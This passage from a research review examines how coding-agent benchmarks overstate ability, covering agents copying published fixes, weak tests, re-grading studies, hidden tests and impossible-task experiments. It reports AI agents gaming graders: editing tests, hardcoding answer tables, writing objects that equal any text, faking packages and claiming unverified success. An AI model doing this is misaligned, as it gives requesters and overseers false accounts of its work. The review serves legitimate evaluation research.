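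The 74% assumes, among other things, that the auditor was right, and Jain does not report the auditor's error rate. The broad conclusion would hold even if the auditor made many mistakes. The 14.1-point drop would amount to half of the successes with real lookups only if nearly half of the lookups the auditor counted among the successes were false alarms. Chance matters less, because with one attempt at each of 731 tasks, the drop has a margin of error of about 4 points, which puts q between roughly 67% and 82%.

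The calculation also assumes that the sealed environment blocked every lookup and nothing else, but the environment probably blocked other things too and missed some lookups. An agent without web access cannot read documentation, and one without project history cannot see why earlier developers wrote the code as they did. If Opus lost some points as a result, fewer of its lookups were necessary than the calculation suggests. But a package registry may offer a later release of the same software with the bug already fixed. If Opus found any fixes that way, its sealed score is still too high.

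The drop is also specific to Cursor's setup. Jain notes that agents tried to cheat more often when the instructions told them to keep working without stopping. SWE-bench's maintainers have removed later project history from their task environments, but Cursor used copies made before that fix.

Cursor has a commercial interest in these results, because Composer competes with Anthropic's models for coding work. Jain also uses the findings to argue for benchmarks built from private code, such as Cursor's own CursorBench. However, the results also reflect badly on Composer, which makes it less likely that Cursor published them only to discredit a rival. Composer had the largest drop of any model on SWE-Bench Pro, and Jain says Cursor does not treat Composer's standard score there as reliable.

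### When the shortcut is hard to close

The company Poolside found the same problem while training its model Laguna M.1. *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* (Adams, Patankar and Martin, 2026) reports that one training run's score on SWE-Bench Pro jumped by 20% over a weekend, to about 64%, which would have put it first on the leaderboard, ahead of much larger models. The team became suspicious because scores on other benchmarks had not jumped. They found that the task environments still contained the projects' later history, and the agent had learned to search it for the fix.

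This is a real case of training against a flawed grader, but it does not show how large the effect was, because Adams and colleagues do not report the score after they removed the history. Some of the increase may have been real learning. The earlier score was about 44% if the 20% means percentage points, or about 53% if it means a relative increase.

Removing the history did not end the cheating, because agents then looked for the projects on GitHub. Poolside considered blocking the site, but the software that set up and graded the tasks also needed it, and agents had legitimate reasons to read other projects' code there. Blocking it worked well for the SWE-bench family, but some agents then turned to web archives, other code-hosting sites and package registries. One tried to download a published release of Astropy, an astronomy library, to read the file it was supposed to repair. Cursor's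 sealed environment leaves such package registries open.

Some tasks require internet access, so evaluators can't cut it off to prevent cheating. Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, includes one in which the agent has to download a video of the text adventure *Zork* and extract the player's moves from it. In one run, GPT-5.4 used its internet access to search for a written list of the moves on a site for speedrunners, who compete to finish games quickly.

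In such cases, evaluators can forbid the shortcut and run the agent again. Poolside added a sentence to its SWE-Bench Pro tasks that prohibited copying solutions from the web or the project's history. In early tests this reduced cheating but did not eliminate it. A rerun still needs an audit, and the evaluator has to decide how to score the remaining cheating, but that decision affects fewer runs.

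### Gaps caused by other shortcuts

Looking up a published fix is only one way to get an undeserved score. Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, propose a general measure and an audit method called HackDetect. They define the "Mislead gap" as:

G = S_exploit − S_intended

The gap G is the score an agent gets through a shortcut (S_exploit) minus its score on the same task without the shortcut (S_intended). On pass/fail tasks, the average G over runs that passed by cheating is 1 − q, where q is the fraction of those runs that would have passed without cheating. Cursor's figures for Opus 4.8 therefore imply an average gap of about 0.26 per successful lookup.

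HackDetect uses a model judge to check whether the benchmark made a shortcut available, whether the shortcut affected the agent's run, and whether the affected work received credit. All three must be true. If an agent reads a hidden answer file but doesn't use it, the score stands. The judge has to cite the part of the record that supports each finding, and software checks that the cited passages exist. Shao and colleagues calculate G only where they have a real score for comparison, for instance from a rerun after a repair; the judge does not estimate it.

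Five such cases turned up, with gaps from 0.447 to 1.00 on a scale where 1 is full marks. In one, the WildClawBench benchmark gave full credit to an empty submission, so the whole score was undeserved. A search for suspicious behaviour might miss a case like this, because an agent can get the undeserved score without cheating.

Another case was a test of causal reasoning, in which a program had to work out from data which variables cause which. The software that generated the data always listed causes before their effects. One program's score rose from 0.018 to 0.639 when it considered only variables listed earlier as possible causes. The code looks legitimate to a reader who doesn't know how the software ordered the variables.

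The five gaps are not typical of benchmarks, and Shao and colleagues do not claim they are. The causal test was a probe they built deliberately, and two cases came from problems the developers of another benchmark, EdgeBench, had found while building it. The smallest gap, 0.447, comes from Frontier Science, a set of research questions based on published papers. Runs whose answers closely matched the source paper averaged 0.850, and the others averaged 0.403. The difference may partly reflect other weaknesses in the runs that did not find the paper, so it is weaker evidence than a rerun with the papers blocked.

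As on Cybench, hack rates on SWE-Bench Pro differ widely between audits. HackDetect confirmed a problem in 14 (10.8%) of the 130 trajectories that Shao and colleagues had selected as suspicious, while Cursor's auditor found lookups in 63% of all successful attempts. Both audits mainly examined Claude Opus 4.8, but the agents may have had different instructions and internet access, and HackDetect requires stronger evidence. Subtracting Cursor's 14.1 points from an Opus score reported elsewhere would therefore be a mistake.

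HackDetect also misses some cheating. In 53 human-labelled Frontier Science trajectories, it found 29 of the 38 in which the agent had copied from the source. If researchers rescored runs using only its verdicts, about a quarter of the copied answers would still receive credit.

### Whether looking up a fix should count against an agent

One could object that the sealed scores penalize good engineering. A developer who finds a bug in a public library will often check whether someone has already fixed it, and an employer would be annoyed to pay for a day's work on a problem with a published solution.

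Whether an open-web score is misleading depends on what it is supposed to measure. Developers usually cite SWE-Bench Pro as evidence that a model can fix bugs, including ones nobody has fixed yet. A new bug has no merged pull request to find, so an open-web score on old bugs overstates how well the agent will do on new ones, even if every patch the agent copied was good. Jain accepts that some evaluations should test how well agents use everything around a real codebase, and that broad access can be part of such a task, but objects to scores that mix this skill with the ability to repair code.

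Shao and colleagues similarly argue that actions can undermine a score without breaking any rule. Searching the web, storing results for later use and reading project files are all ordinary work, but any of them can undermine a score if it replaces the ability that the benchmark is meant to measure.

Some cases are hard to classify even when the purpose is clear. Adams and colleagues describe a Terminal-Bench task in which the agent had to write a program that renders an image by tracing rays of light. The agent searched for related problems and found a small, well-known renderer that had inspired the task but was not its solution. Adapting that code takes skill, and engineers often do it. Adams and colleagues decline to call it cheating outright, but an auditor with a strict rule against finding reference code online might.

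For a user, the relevant score depends on how many of their problems already have a published solution. If that share is u, and the user's tasks otherwise resemble SWE-Bench Pro's, Cursor's figures for Opus 4.8 give an expected pass rate of:

87.1u + 73.0(1 − u)

With u at 10%, the result is 74.4%. A team that mostly applies known fixes to old versions of public software might expect a score closer to 87%, and a team working on its own private code might expect one closer to 73%. The 73% estimate may be slightly low, because that team's agents could still read documentation on the web. Testing on private code would be fairer for such a team, because evaluators can allow web access when the fix was never published online.

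## Re-grading accepted solutions with stronger tests

A wrong patch can pass weak tests without exploiting a shortcut, so closing shortcuts doesn't catch it. In re-grading, researchers write stronger tests and run them on saved patches that passed the original tests.

### How re-grading works

*UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) collected patches that had passed the benchmark's tests and looked for inputs on which they behaved differently from the reference fix, which is normally the patch that the project merged. In one task from seaborn, a Python plotting library, a curve-fitting function had to handle missing values in its two inputs, x and y. The original test covered only data with gaps in both. A language model wrote a test with a gap in x alone, which the reference fix handled but which made one agent's patch stop with an error. Two of the researchers reviewed such differences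 by hand to decide whether the original tests were at fault. The team then added the new tests to the benchmark and scored the saved patches again.

Researchers have to check the new tests before rescoring, because models often write broken ones. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, asked a model for tests that would catch known wrong patches. Of the 105 tests that gave a clear result, 65 (61.9%) also rejected the reference fix, for reasons such as a wrong import path. Asking another model to check the tests is a poor substitute for running them. When a model judge declared tests sound, meaning that they would accept the reference fix and reject the wrong patch, it was wrong in 30 of the 61 cases that Rajan could settle by running the test.

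Running each new test on the reference fix filters out broken tests, but not tests so narrow that they reject other correct solutions. Careful re-graders therefore also run each new test on other patches they believe are correct.

Adding tests can only turn passes into fails, so the pass rate can never rise. If a′ and f′ are the grader's error rates with the new tests and P′ is the new pass rate, then:

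P − P′ = (1 − C)(a − a′) + C(f′ − f)

Of the attempts that now fail, the first term is the share of all attempts that were false passes, and the second is the share that were good. A study that reports only the fall in the pass rate gives their sum.

Suppose 20 of 100 passing patches are wrong, and new tests reject 20 patches, of which 12 are wrong and 8 are correct. The number of passes is now 80, which matches the number of correct patches only by coincidence. Eight wrong patches still pass and eight correct ones now fail, so the number of wrong verdicts has fallen only from 20 to 16. New tests reduce the number of wrong verdicts only if more than half of the patches they reject are wrong.

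### Early studies

Aleithan, Xue and colleagues (2024), in *SWE-Bench+*, did this comparison by hand, without writing tests. They examined 251 passing patches from one GPT-4 agent on SWE-bench and judged 78 of them (31%) to be wrong, incomplete or in the wrong place. For another 82, the issue or its comments already contained the solution. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, automated the search with PatchDiff, which uses a model to write tests that pass on one patch and fail on another. Of 877 passing patches from three agents on SWE-bench Verified, 29.6% behaved differently from the merged fix on at least one such test. SWE-bench runs only the test files that the pull request changed, so they also ran each project's whole test suite, which by itself exposed 7.8% of the passing patches as wrong. Yu, Zhu and colleagues then found 345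 wrong patches across SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Lite, a 300-task subset. Of the 169 on Verified, they found 77 only after repairing the program that reads the test logs, which had misread test names in more than half of the tasks.

### SWE-ABS

*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) searches for weaknesses more systematically, in two stages. In the first, GPT-5 writes extra tests from the issue, the reference fix and the original tests. It is prompted again to remove anything that depends on details particular to the reference fix, such as the exact wording of an error message. Software then traces which nearby lines of code affect the changed lines or are affected by them, and GPT-5 writes tests for any of these lines that no test has run yet.

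In the second stage, GPT-5 writes flawed variants of the reference fix that still pass the original tests. In one task, from the astronomy library Astropy, the code must read a file format regardless of capitalisation. The flawed variant recognises "NO" and "no" as marking a missing value, but not "No". Three models vote on whether each variant behaves differently from the reference. If a flawed variant passes, GPT-5 writes a test to catch it. If an equivalent variant fails, GPT-5 loosens the test that rejected it. On a sample of 100 variants, the models agreed with humans about equivalence 98% of the time.

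The researchers ran the new tests on 11,041 patches that had passed SWE-bench Verified, from the 30 highest-ranked agents at the end of 2025.

| Tests added | Tasks in which they rejected a passing patch | Patches rejected | Average fall in pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| UTBoost | 10 of 500 | 105 (1.0%) | 0.7 points |
| SWE-ABS, leaving out 53 tasks with overfitted tests | 206 of 500 | 1,683 (15.2%) | 11.2 points |
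| SWE-ABS, with those tests corrected | 251 of 500 | 2,184 (19.8%) | 14.6 points |

All 30 agents changed rank on the leaderboard. TRAE, an agent running ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-Code, fell from first to fifth as its score dropped from 78.8% to 62.2%. An agent running Gemini 3 Pro took first place, although its score also dropped, from 77.4% to 65.4%.

The changes in ranking are weak evidence of bad tests, because the 30 agents had started within 8.4 points of one another and a difference of one or two tasks could move an agent by a place. Even UTBoost's tests, which lowered scores by less than a point, changed 24 of the 30 positions. The drops in score are more informative. They ranged from 10.6 to 18.4 points, so subtracting the average of 14.6 from every agent's score would be off by up to 4 points.

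It would be much further off for weak models. Yu, Cao and colleagues also re-graded 29 models running in the same simple agent software. GPT-4o's score fell by only 6.4 points, from 23.2% to 16.8%, because it had fewer passes to lose. As a share of their passes, the five weakest models lost 25–30% and the five strongest lost 21–25%, as would be expected from a grader with fixed error rates.

SWE-Bench Pro also has weak tests, although its tasks are harder and human writers had clarified their descriptions. In a sample of 150 tasks that at least one agent had passed, the new tests rejected a patch that the original tests had accepted in 97, and scores fell by 16.5 points on average.

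#### Tests that copied the reference too closely

Yu, Cao and colleagues inspected the results for all 500 tasks by hand and found 53 with new tests that required a detail specific to the reference fix. In one of these tasks, the testing tool pytest crashes when it tries to display a value made of raw bytes. The reference fix displays the value safely but also shortens it to 42 characters. A generated test therefore required the output to be no longer than 42 characters, a limit that isn't in the issue. A patch that stopped the crash but used the display function's normal limit of 240 characters could fail.

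The researchers rewrote or deleted such checks and measured the 14.6-point fall with the corrected tests. The fall would have been 11.2 points if the 53 tasks had kept their original tests.

The corrected tests still reject an unusually large number of patches. The last two rows of the table differ by 501 patches, or about 9.5 for each of the 53 tasks, compared with an average of 3.8 for the other 447 tasks. These 53 tasks may have had weaker tests to begin with, but the correction may also have left some excessive requirements.

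The paper's "false-negative rate" of 10.6% is the share of tasks (53 of 500) that received an overfitted test. It is different from f, the share of good patches that the grader rejects, which the paper does not estimate. Two of the researchers sorted 100 of the rejected patches by fault and found 47 logic errors and 35 incomplete fixes, among others. But they had no category for good patches that the tests had wrongly rejected, so we can't tell from their counts how often that happened.

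### Wrong patches that agents submitted

Rajan applied the same method to training data. Developers often train coding models on records of earlier agents' work, called trajectories, keeping only those that passed the tests. If the tests are weak, the model learns from wrong fixes. One such set, from SWE-smith, contains 5,016 trajectories. Each of its tasks is working code with a bug deliberately added, and the reference fix restores the original code.

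In a first pass, Rajan took one trajectory per task from 12 projects, leaving out patches identical to the reference fix. For each task, a model wrote a short program that called the changed code with several inputs, and the program ran on both versions.

| Passing patches | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Compared with the reference fix | 873 | 100% |
| Behave differently on some input | 530 | 60.7% |
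| Behave differently on an input the issue describes | 169 | 19.4% |
| Judged to be wrong fixes by a model reviewer | 60 | 6.9% |

Many of the differences were harmless, such as a change in the order of results. Counting every difference as an error would have given a rate of wrong patches nearly nine times as high as counting only confirmed wrong fixes. A second model reviewer agreed with 56 of the 60 verdicts and marked 32 more patches as wrong, which puts the rate of wrong patches between 6.4% and 10.5%. The wrong fixes included a login service that had dropped its security checks and a patch that treated the exact path used in the test as a special case.

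A further pass over the remaining trajectories brought the total to 324 wrong fixes. Dividing this count of confirmed cases by 5,016 would not give a reliable rate, because the two passes used different models and review rules, and some trajectories did not yield a patch that Rajan could compare. For 290 of the 324, Rajan produced a test that the reference fix passes and the wrong patch fails. No such test worked for the other 34.

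NVIDIA's Open-SWE-Traces, a newer public dataset released in October 2026, appears to have a lower rate of wrong fixes. Rajan sampled 400 of its passing attempts and obtained a result for 384. Nine of the 384 were wrong fixes (2.3%, with a 95% interval of 1.2% to 4.4%). In two of the nine, the tests checked only unrelated changes that developers had included in the same pull request, so a patch could ignore the issue and still pass.

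The lowest share of accepted solutions found to be wrong comes from a public leaderboard. Rajan examined 1,344 passing patches from five of the highest-scoring models on DeepSWE 1.1, a recent coding benchmark. Of these, 542 gave different results from the reference on something the instructions required. Two model reviewers both called 47 of them wrong, and a stricter review confirmed 12, or 0.9% of the patches examined. Rajan contrasts this with TestJack, an audit by Yao and colleagues that rejected 43.5% of passing attempts on DeepSWE. The audits covered different models and attempts, and they used different standards of proof. TestJack required a test to accept the reference fix. Rajan also required the patch to differ from the reference on a stated requirement, and three model reviews to agree.

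Rajan's strict rule probably misses real errors, and the paper treats its counts as lower bounds. But models alone judged which of these submitted patches were wrong, so some confirmed cases may be mistaken.

### Wrong patches that an auditor could construct

An auditor can also try to build a wrong patch that passes, even if no agent has submitted one. Rajan did this on 100 tasks from *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026), whose developers had repaired or retired 480 of the benchmark's 731 tasks. Claude Sonnet 5.5 tried to build such a patch twice for each task, once with only the information an agent would have and once with the tests as well. For 23 tasks, it produced a patch that passed the benchmark's tests but failed an extra test that the reference fix passed. One of these patches was supposed to rewrite database queries but was just a table of answers to the 16 queries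 in the tests. For another 35 tasks, Rajan could not determine whether a passing patch was correct.

The 23% is a share of tasks, so it does not mean that 23% of passes on SWE-Bench Pro V2 are wrong. The two measures differ widely on DeepSWE, where the attacker got a wrong patch through on 9 of 112 tasks (8.0%), while Rajan confirmed 0.9% of the submitted passing patches as wrong. An agent trying to fix the bug has little reason to build a table of test answers, particularly when it cannot see the tests.

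The share of vulnerable tasks also depends on the attacker. On 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote a wrong patch that passed the tests for 22.4%, and Sonnet 5.5 did so for 57.8%. Both had seen part of the reference fix as an example of what not to write. When Sonnet 5.5 was not shown the fix, its rate was 32.0%. It then often solved the task by accident, and 28 of its 91 passing "wrong" patches matched the reference fix. An audit that counted every successful attack as a defect in the tests would have wrongly included these correct patches.

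Constructed patches matter most when the tests are used as a training reward or when an agent can retry until a patch passes, because both can lead agents to submit patches they would rarely submit in a single honest attempt. The patches that agents submitted are the relevant evidence for judging an existing leaderboard.

### How often the re-grader is wrong

*What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared a re-grader's verdicts with human ones. The study audited SWE-Gym, a collection of GitHub tasks for training coding agents. A small model had produced 1,854 distinct passing patches on a set of audited tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol each judged every patch without seeing the reference fix or the tests.

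A patch counted as a false pass only if both models called it wrong and a script confirmed that it changed behavior the merged reference fix left alone. The script had to give the same result on the original code and on the code with the reference fix, but a different result on the code with the agent's patch. By this rule, 26.1% of the passing patches were false passes. Both models called 36.6% correct, and the remaining 37.3% were undetermined.

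Two of the researchers then examined 15 of the alleged false passes without knowing the verdicts. One judged 10 of the patches wrong and the other judged 12 wrong, so the re-grader was right in 67% (95% interval 42% to 85%) or 80% (55% to 93%) of cases. The intervals are wide because the sample had only 15 patches. Each researcher also found one wrong patch among 15 that both models had called correct.

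If these rates held for all 1,854 patches, about 17–21% would be confirmed false passes, instead of 26%. About another 2% would be wrong patches that the models had cleared. The total share of wrong passes could be from about 20% to 60%, depending on how many of the undetermined patches are wrong. So even a rule that requires agreement between two models and a working counterexample may be wrong about a fifth to a third of the patches it rejects, while leaving many others unresolved.

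The researchers turned the counterexamples into 493 new tests. They kept a test only if it accepted the reference fix and every other passing patch that they had not labelled a false pass. This rule protects good alternative solutions, but it limits how many tasks the researchers can strengthen. They could not add a test to 81 of the 224 tasks with a false pass, usually because there was no other acceptable patch to check it against. In a later sample of passing patches, the new tests caught only a quarter of the false passes.

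They also trained a model with the new tests as part of its reward. On the affected tasks, its training pass rate was about 13 points lower than that of a model trained without the new tests. Re-grading the latter model's saved patches with the new tests lowered its pass rate by about as much. This shows that the two models behaved almost alike, and that the lower pass rate came mostly from stricter grading rather than a change in the model.

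### When a stricter test is a better one

Using the reference fix as the standard for re-grading means assuming that the requester wanted everything the fix does. This assumption has some support, because the maintainers merged the fix and lived with its behaviour. But merging it shows only that they found that behaviour acceptable, and they might also have accepted an alternative.

Wang and colleagues examined 77 patches that passed the original tests but behaved differently from the merged fix. They judged 22 wrong and four correct, and could not decide on the other 51 because the issue did not specify the behaviour in question. In one undecided case, saving a figure in the plotting library Matplotlib caused a crash. The agent's patch prevented the crash but left the reloaded figure without its canvas, the object on which the library draws it. The merged fix kept the canvas available. The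 issue did not specify whether the user needed the canvas.

Wang and colleagues estimate that 11% of all passing patches are wrong, counting only the patches they were sure about, and that this inflates pass rates by about 6 points. If all the undecided patches were wrong too, the share of wrong patches would be about 31%. More tests would not narrow this range, because the uncertainty is about what the requester wanted.

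The clearest evidence that a new test reflects the requester's wishes is a statement in the task. In one issue for the web framework Django, the requester asked for a "Save as new" button to depend on whether the user may add records. An agent's patch also required permission to change records, so it hid the button from users who could add records but not change them. A test that rejects this patch enforces a requirement stated in the issue.

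A requester can also reasonably expect a fix to leave working features alone, even if the issue doesn't mention them. In a task from the mathematics library SymPy, a safety check for imaginary coordinates was rejecting ordinary points under one setting. An agent's patch switched off the check for that setting, which let imaginary coordinates through. The merged fix repaired the check instead. Zhang and colleagues based their rule on this kind of damage. Such damage is a stronger reason to reject a patch than a difference in new behaviour, but the rule misses fixes that are only incomplete.

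A third check is to run the new test on independent solutions. If several patches that experts consider good all fail it, the test probably encodes one developer's choice. Shared failures among agents' patches are weaker evidence, because agents can all make the same mistake. In the main example in *SWE-ABS*, Django has to pass a database password to another program through an environment variable, which must be text. The new test supplies a number as the password. The merged fix converts it to text, but 25 agent patches don't, so they fail. The failure is real, but only someone who knows how projects configure Django could say whether a maintainer would send a patch back over it.

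Adding stronger tests also doesn't help when the original ones are too strict. Zhang and colleagues used models to judge the checks in 2,001 SWE-Gym tasks, and 1,091 of the tasks had at least one check that rejected a reasonable fix. The two human annotators agreed with the models on 33 of 45 such checks. Adding tests to one of these tasks may remove some false passes, but good patches that failed before will still fail. If the old pass rate was above the true completion rate, the new one could fall below it by a larger margin.

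The most direct evidence would be the requester's own verdict on the rejected patches, but none of these studies asked project maintainers for one. Maintainers in METR's reviews have already judged 265 passing patches from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified. Someone could run the SWE-ABS tests on those patches and check whether the ones that fail are the ones that maintainers said did not fix the issue or broke other code.

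In the published totals, SWE-ABS rejected a passing patch in 80% of Sphinx tasks, 47% of pytest tasks and 28% of scikit-learn tasks, but the gap between tests and maintainers was widest for pytest. Three projects are too few to draw a conclusion from, and the two studies covered different agents. A patch-by-patch comparison would also show how many of the rejected patches a maintainer would have merged. That number is needed to tell how much of the 14.6-point fall comes from removing false passes and how much from rejecting good work.

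## Experiments with hidden tests and impossible tasks

Researchers who write stronger tests after the fact have to argue about what the requester wanted. In an experiment, they can settle part of that question before running the agent, by writing the request and the tests together and deciding which tests the agent may see.

### Hidden tests that combine features

In SpecBench, Zhao and colleagues ask agents to build 30 pieces of systems software, from a JSON parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. The agent receives a written specification, some starter code and the visible single-feature tests, which it can run as it works. The held-out tests, which combine features, then judge the finished program. An average task has 59 visible tests and 93 held-out ones, and a reference program passes them all, so every task is possible. The gap is:

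Δ = s_visible − s_held-out

Both terms of Δ are shares of tests that one program passes, so Δ differs from P − C, which compares shares of attempts. A program that fails a fifth of the held-out tests has a modest gap but may be useless to the requester.

On the SQL database task, one agent wrote a separate handler for each operation and passed every visible test. One held-out query joins employees to departments, groups the result by a column added by the join, and filters the groups. The program failed on this query because its grouping code could not find that column. The program passed 35% of the held-out tests, 65 points below its score on the visible tests. However, the task has only 11 held-out tests, and passing four of them is compatible with a true pass rate anywhere from 15% to 65%.

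Zhao and colleagues tested GPT-5.2-Codex, Claude Opus 4.6 and several Chinese models, all since overtaken by newer releases. Nearly all scored close to full marks on the visible tests, so those scores hardly distinguish the models. Scores on the held-out tests vary widely, and the gap between visible and held-out scores is larger for models that do worse on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam. Strong models also have substantial gaps. Claude Opus 4.6's was 43 to 48 points, depending on the software that chose which draft to develop further.

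The gap also grows with the size of the reference program. The largest gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000. The 90th-percentile gap rises by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in size, though size doesn't explain most of the variation (R² is 0.21).

Zhao and colleagues attribute the growth to interactions between features, which increase faster than the number of features. Ten features form 45 pairs, and twenty form 190. An agent that works through the visible tests one by one has little reason to build the shared structure that makes features work together. The test suites may also contribute, because the long tasks have about nine times as much code as the short ones but almost the same number of visible tests (an average of 54, compared with 53), so each test has to cover far more code.

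The clearest case of harm from visible tests is the C "compiler" that stored answers in a table. It passed 97% of the visible tests and 0% of the held-out ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones, but the search software kept the table because its visible score was higher.

### What else can produce a gap

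Zhao and colleagues treat any positive Δ as reward hacking, but a program can have one without any cheating or tuning to the tests. Suppose each feature works 95% of the time and each held-out test needs four features to work at once. If failures are independent, the program passes 95% of single-feature tests and 0.95⁴, or 81%, of combined ones, a gap of 14 points.

A third set of tests would separate these explanations. Let V be the pass rate on visible single-feature tests, V′ the rate on hidden tests of the same kind, and H the rate on hidden combined tests. Then:

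V − H = (V − V′) + (V′ − H)

The first bracket measures how closely the program fits the tests that the agent saw. It includes memorised answers and honest debugging that fixed only the visible cases. Researchers can tell these apart by reading the code or the trajectory. The second bracket measures how much harder the combined tests are. SpecBench has no V′, but Zhao and colleagues inspected generated programs. They found that deliberate exploits were rare and that features failed to work together much more often.

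Another useful control would be to give some agents the specification without the visible tests. If those agents scored just as badly on the held-out tests, working towards the visible tests could not have caused the failures. SpecBench does not include this comparison, but it has two partial substitutes.

In one experiment, Zhao and colleagues added tests that combine features to the visible suite. The gap on the database task fell from 35 points to 9, which suggests that the agents could combine the features once the tests required it. On the C compiler task the gap grew by 25 points, and on several other tasks it barely moved, as one would expect if the combinations are hard. Zhao and colleagues report only the gap for this experiment, so some of the fall on the database task could come from lower scores on a harder visible suite.

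The other substitute is a C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote under human supervision, without tuning on SpecBench. It passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the held-out ones, a gap of 14.5 points. Nearly all the failures came from invalid programs that a compiler should reject, such as one with a `break` statement outside any loop. Zhao and colleagues count this as reward hacking, because the compiler's developers had used a test suite that contains only valid programs. But the compiler can't have overfitted to SpecBench's visible tests, so the gap reflects a difference between the visible and held-out tests. The true difference may be larger, since about half of the held-out tests come from the suite the developers had used. Without those 150 tests, the held-out score would be about 66%.

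Autonomous agents had a median gap of 55 points on the same task, so the difference between the suites does not explain the whole gap. But a weaker compiler written in good faith would also fail more combined tests, so the experiment cannot show how much of the rest is due to overfitting.

Long tasks are hard even when graders block the known shortcuts. In *Multi-step SWE*, Zeng, Liu and Lin (2026) had agents extend their own code through 5 to 15 requests. Most of the tests were hidden, and the graders were hardened against tampering. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, completed every step in 18.5% of attempts. Failing agents often stopped early and reported success after checking their work only against their own expectations. This difficulty probably explains some of SpecBench's rise with task length.

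Δ is still useful to a requester as a measure of how far visible tests overrate a program, whatever the reason. It has to be read alongside the held-out score, because a program that fails every test has a Δ of zero.

### Tests that contradict the request

Task difficulty is less of a problem if no honest solution can pass. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) changes the tests of existing benchmarks so that they contradict the written task. In the "one-off" version, a single test expects a wrong answer, for example 3 where the specification implies 2. In the "conflicting" version, the tests require two different results for the same input. Agents are instructed to follow the specification, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test is wrong. Every pass is a false pass, so the pass rate, which the paper calls the cheating rate, should be zero.

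Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the changes to the tests. For tasks from SWE-bench Verified, Zhong and colleagues ran the altered tests on the human fix and on the unrepaired code, and removed any task where either passed. This left 349 tasks in each version. They also altered 103 programming-contest problems from LiveCodeBench, but could not check those the same way because the problems have no standard solutions.

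On the one-off SWE-bench tasks, GPT-5 cheated 76% of the time, Claude Sonnet 3.7 70%, Claude Opus 4.1 54%, Claude Sonnet 4 48% and o3 39%. GPT-5 cheated on only 2.9% of the one-off contest problems. The Claude models mostly edited the tests, while the OpenAI models used more varied methods. In one Django task, GPT-5 wrote a class whose objects count as equal to any text, which satisfied two contradictory checks.

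These models date from 2025, so their rates are no guide to current agents. The experiments that change one condition at a time remain informative:

| Change | Tasks | Cheating rate |
|---|---|---|
| From the loosest to the strictest instructions | Conflicting contest problems | GPT-5: 92% to 1%; o3: over 85% to 33% |
| From looser to strict instructions | Conflicting SWE-bench | GPT-5: 66% to 54%; Opus 4.1: 55% to 50% |
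| Adding a way to stop and ask for a human | Conflicting SWE-bench | GPT-5: 54% to 9%; o3: 49% to 12% |
| Allowing several submissions, with feedback | Conflicting SWE-bench | Average of all models: 33% to 38% |

The loosest instructions tell the agent to follow the specification and pass all the tests, but it can't do both. An agent that passes the tests violates the specification but still does part of what it was asked, so the 92% pass rate is weaker evidence of misconduct than the rates under strict instructions.

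Zhong and colleagues also varied agents' access to the tests. Hiding the tests brought cheating close to zero, which is good evidence that the tasks are impossible to pass honestly. But it lowered the agents' scores on the original, solvable tasks. Giving agents read-only access restored those scores and stopped agents from passing by editing tests, though they could still write code that treats the faulty test as a special case.

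### Results for 2026 models

Two studies from autumn 2026 repeated the one-off design with newer models. *Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) used the LiveCodeBench problems. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (Ozer and Nti, 2026) used 20 small Python tasks of its own, each with four correct tests and one that contradicts the specification.

| Model | Cheating in Ghosh's study | Cheating in Ozer and Nti's study |
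|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2 of 60 (3%) | Not tested |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 5 of 90 (6%) | 0 of 120 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 39 of 90 (43%) | 0 of 120 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Not tested | 78 of 120 (65%) |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | Not tested | 83 of 120 (69%) |
| Kimi K3 | Not tested | 83 of 120 (69%) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Not tested | 103 of 120 (86%) |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | Not tested | 120 of 120 (100%) |

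Claude Sonnet 5.5 cheated on 43% of the tasks in one set and none in the other, although both sets use a single wrong test. The problems, instructions and agent software all differed, and neither study determines which of these differences mattered.

Ozer and Nti told agents to follow the specification, but also that the task would be accepted when all tests passed. They later added instructions to give the specification priority, leave the faulty test failing and report the conflict. None of the seven models then cheated in 280 attempts, so the high rates in the table mostly show how models resolve an ambiguous request.

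Agents also differed in what they told the requester. Kimi K3 clearly explained the conflict in 70 of its 83 cheating attempts, whereas Gemini 3.6 Flash did so in none of its 120. The grader records the same false pass in both cases, but a requester who reads Kimi's report would usually learn about the conflict.

Measured cheating rates also depend on what counts as cheating. *The Troy Moment* (Zhang, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash on seven conflicting SWE-bench tasks and counted only edits to the protected tests. The three models made no such edits in 46 attempts when no outside message encouraged one. GPT-5.6 Sol also made none in Ozer and Nti's study, but it cheated in 86% of attempts by changing its own code to satisfy the faulty test. Zhang's measure would not have counted any of those attempts.

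The same approach works for tasks other than writing code. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (Matter, 2026) asked agents to install software that needs a package they could not legitimately obtain. In one setup tool, the agent faked the package in all 16 runs without a rule against it and in 15 of 24 runs with one. The tool recorded most of the runs with faked packages as successes. In a simpler tool with both a direct rule and a clear way to stop and report, two models faked nothing in 16 runs. This agrees with the large effect of the stop option in ImpossibleBench, although Matter's samples are small.

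### Three detectors on the same runs

Researchers don't need a cheating detector for impossible tasks, because an agent can pass them only by cheating. On solvable tasks, they have to distinguish cheating from honest success and honest failure. EvilGenie, by Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025), compares three ways of doing this on 154 hard LiveCodeBench problems. The researchers hold back 30% of each problem's tests, up to a maximum of ten, and the agent can see and edit the rest.

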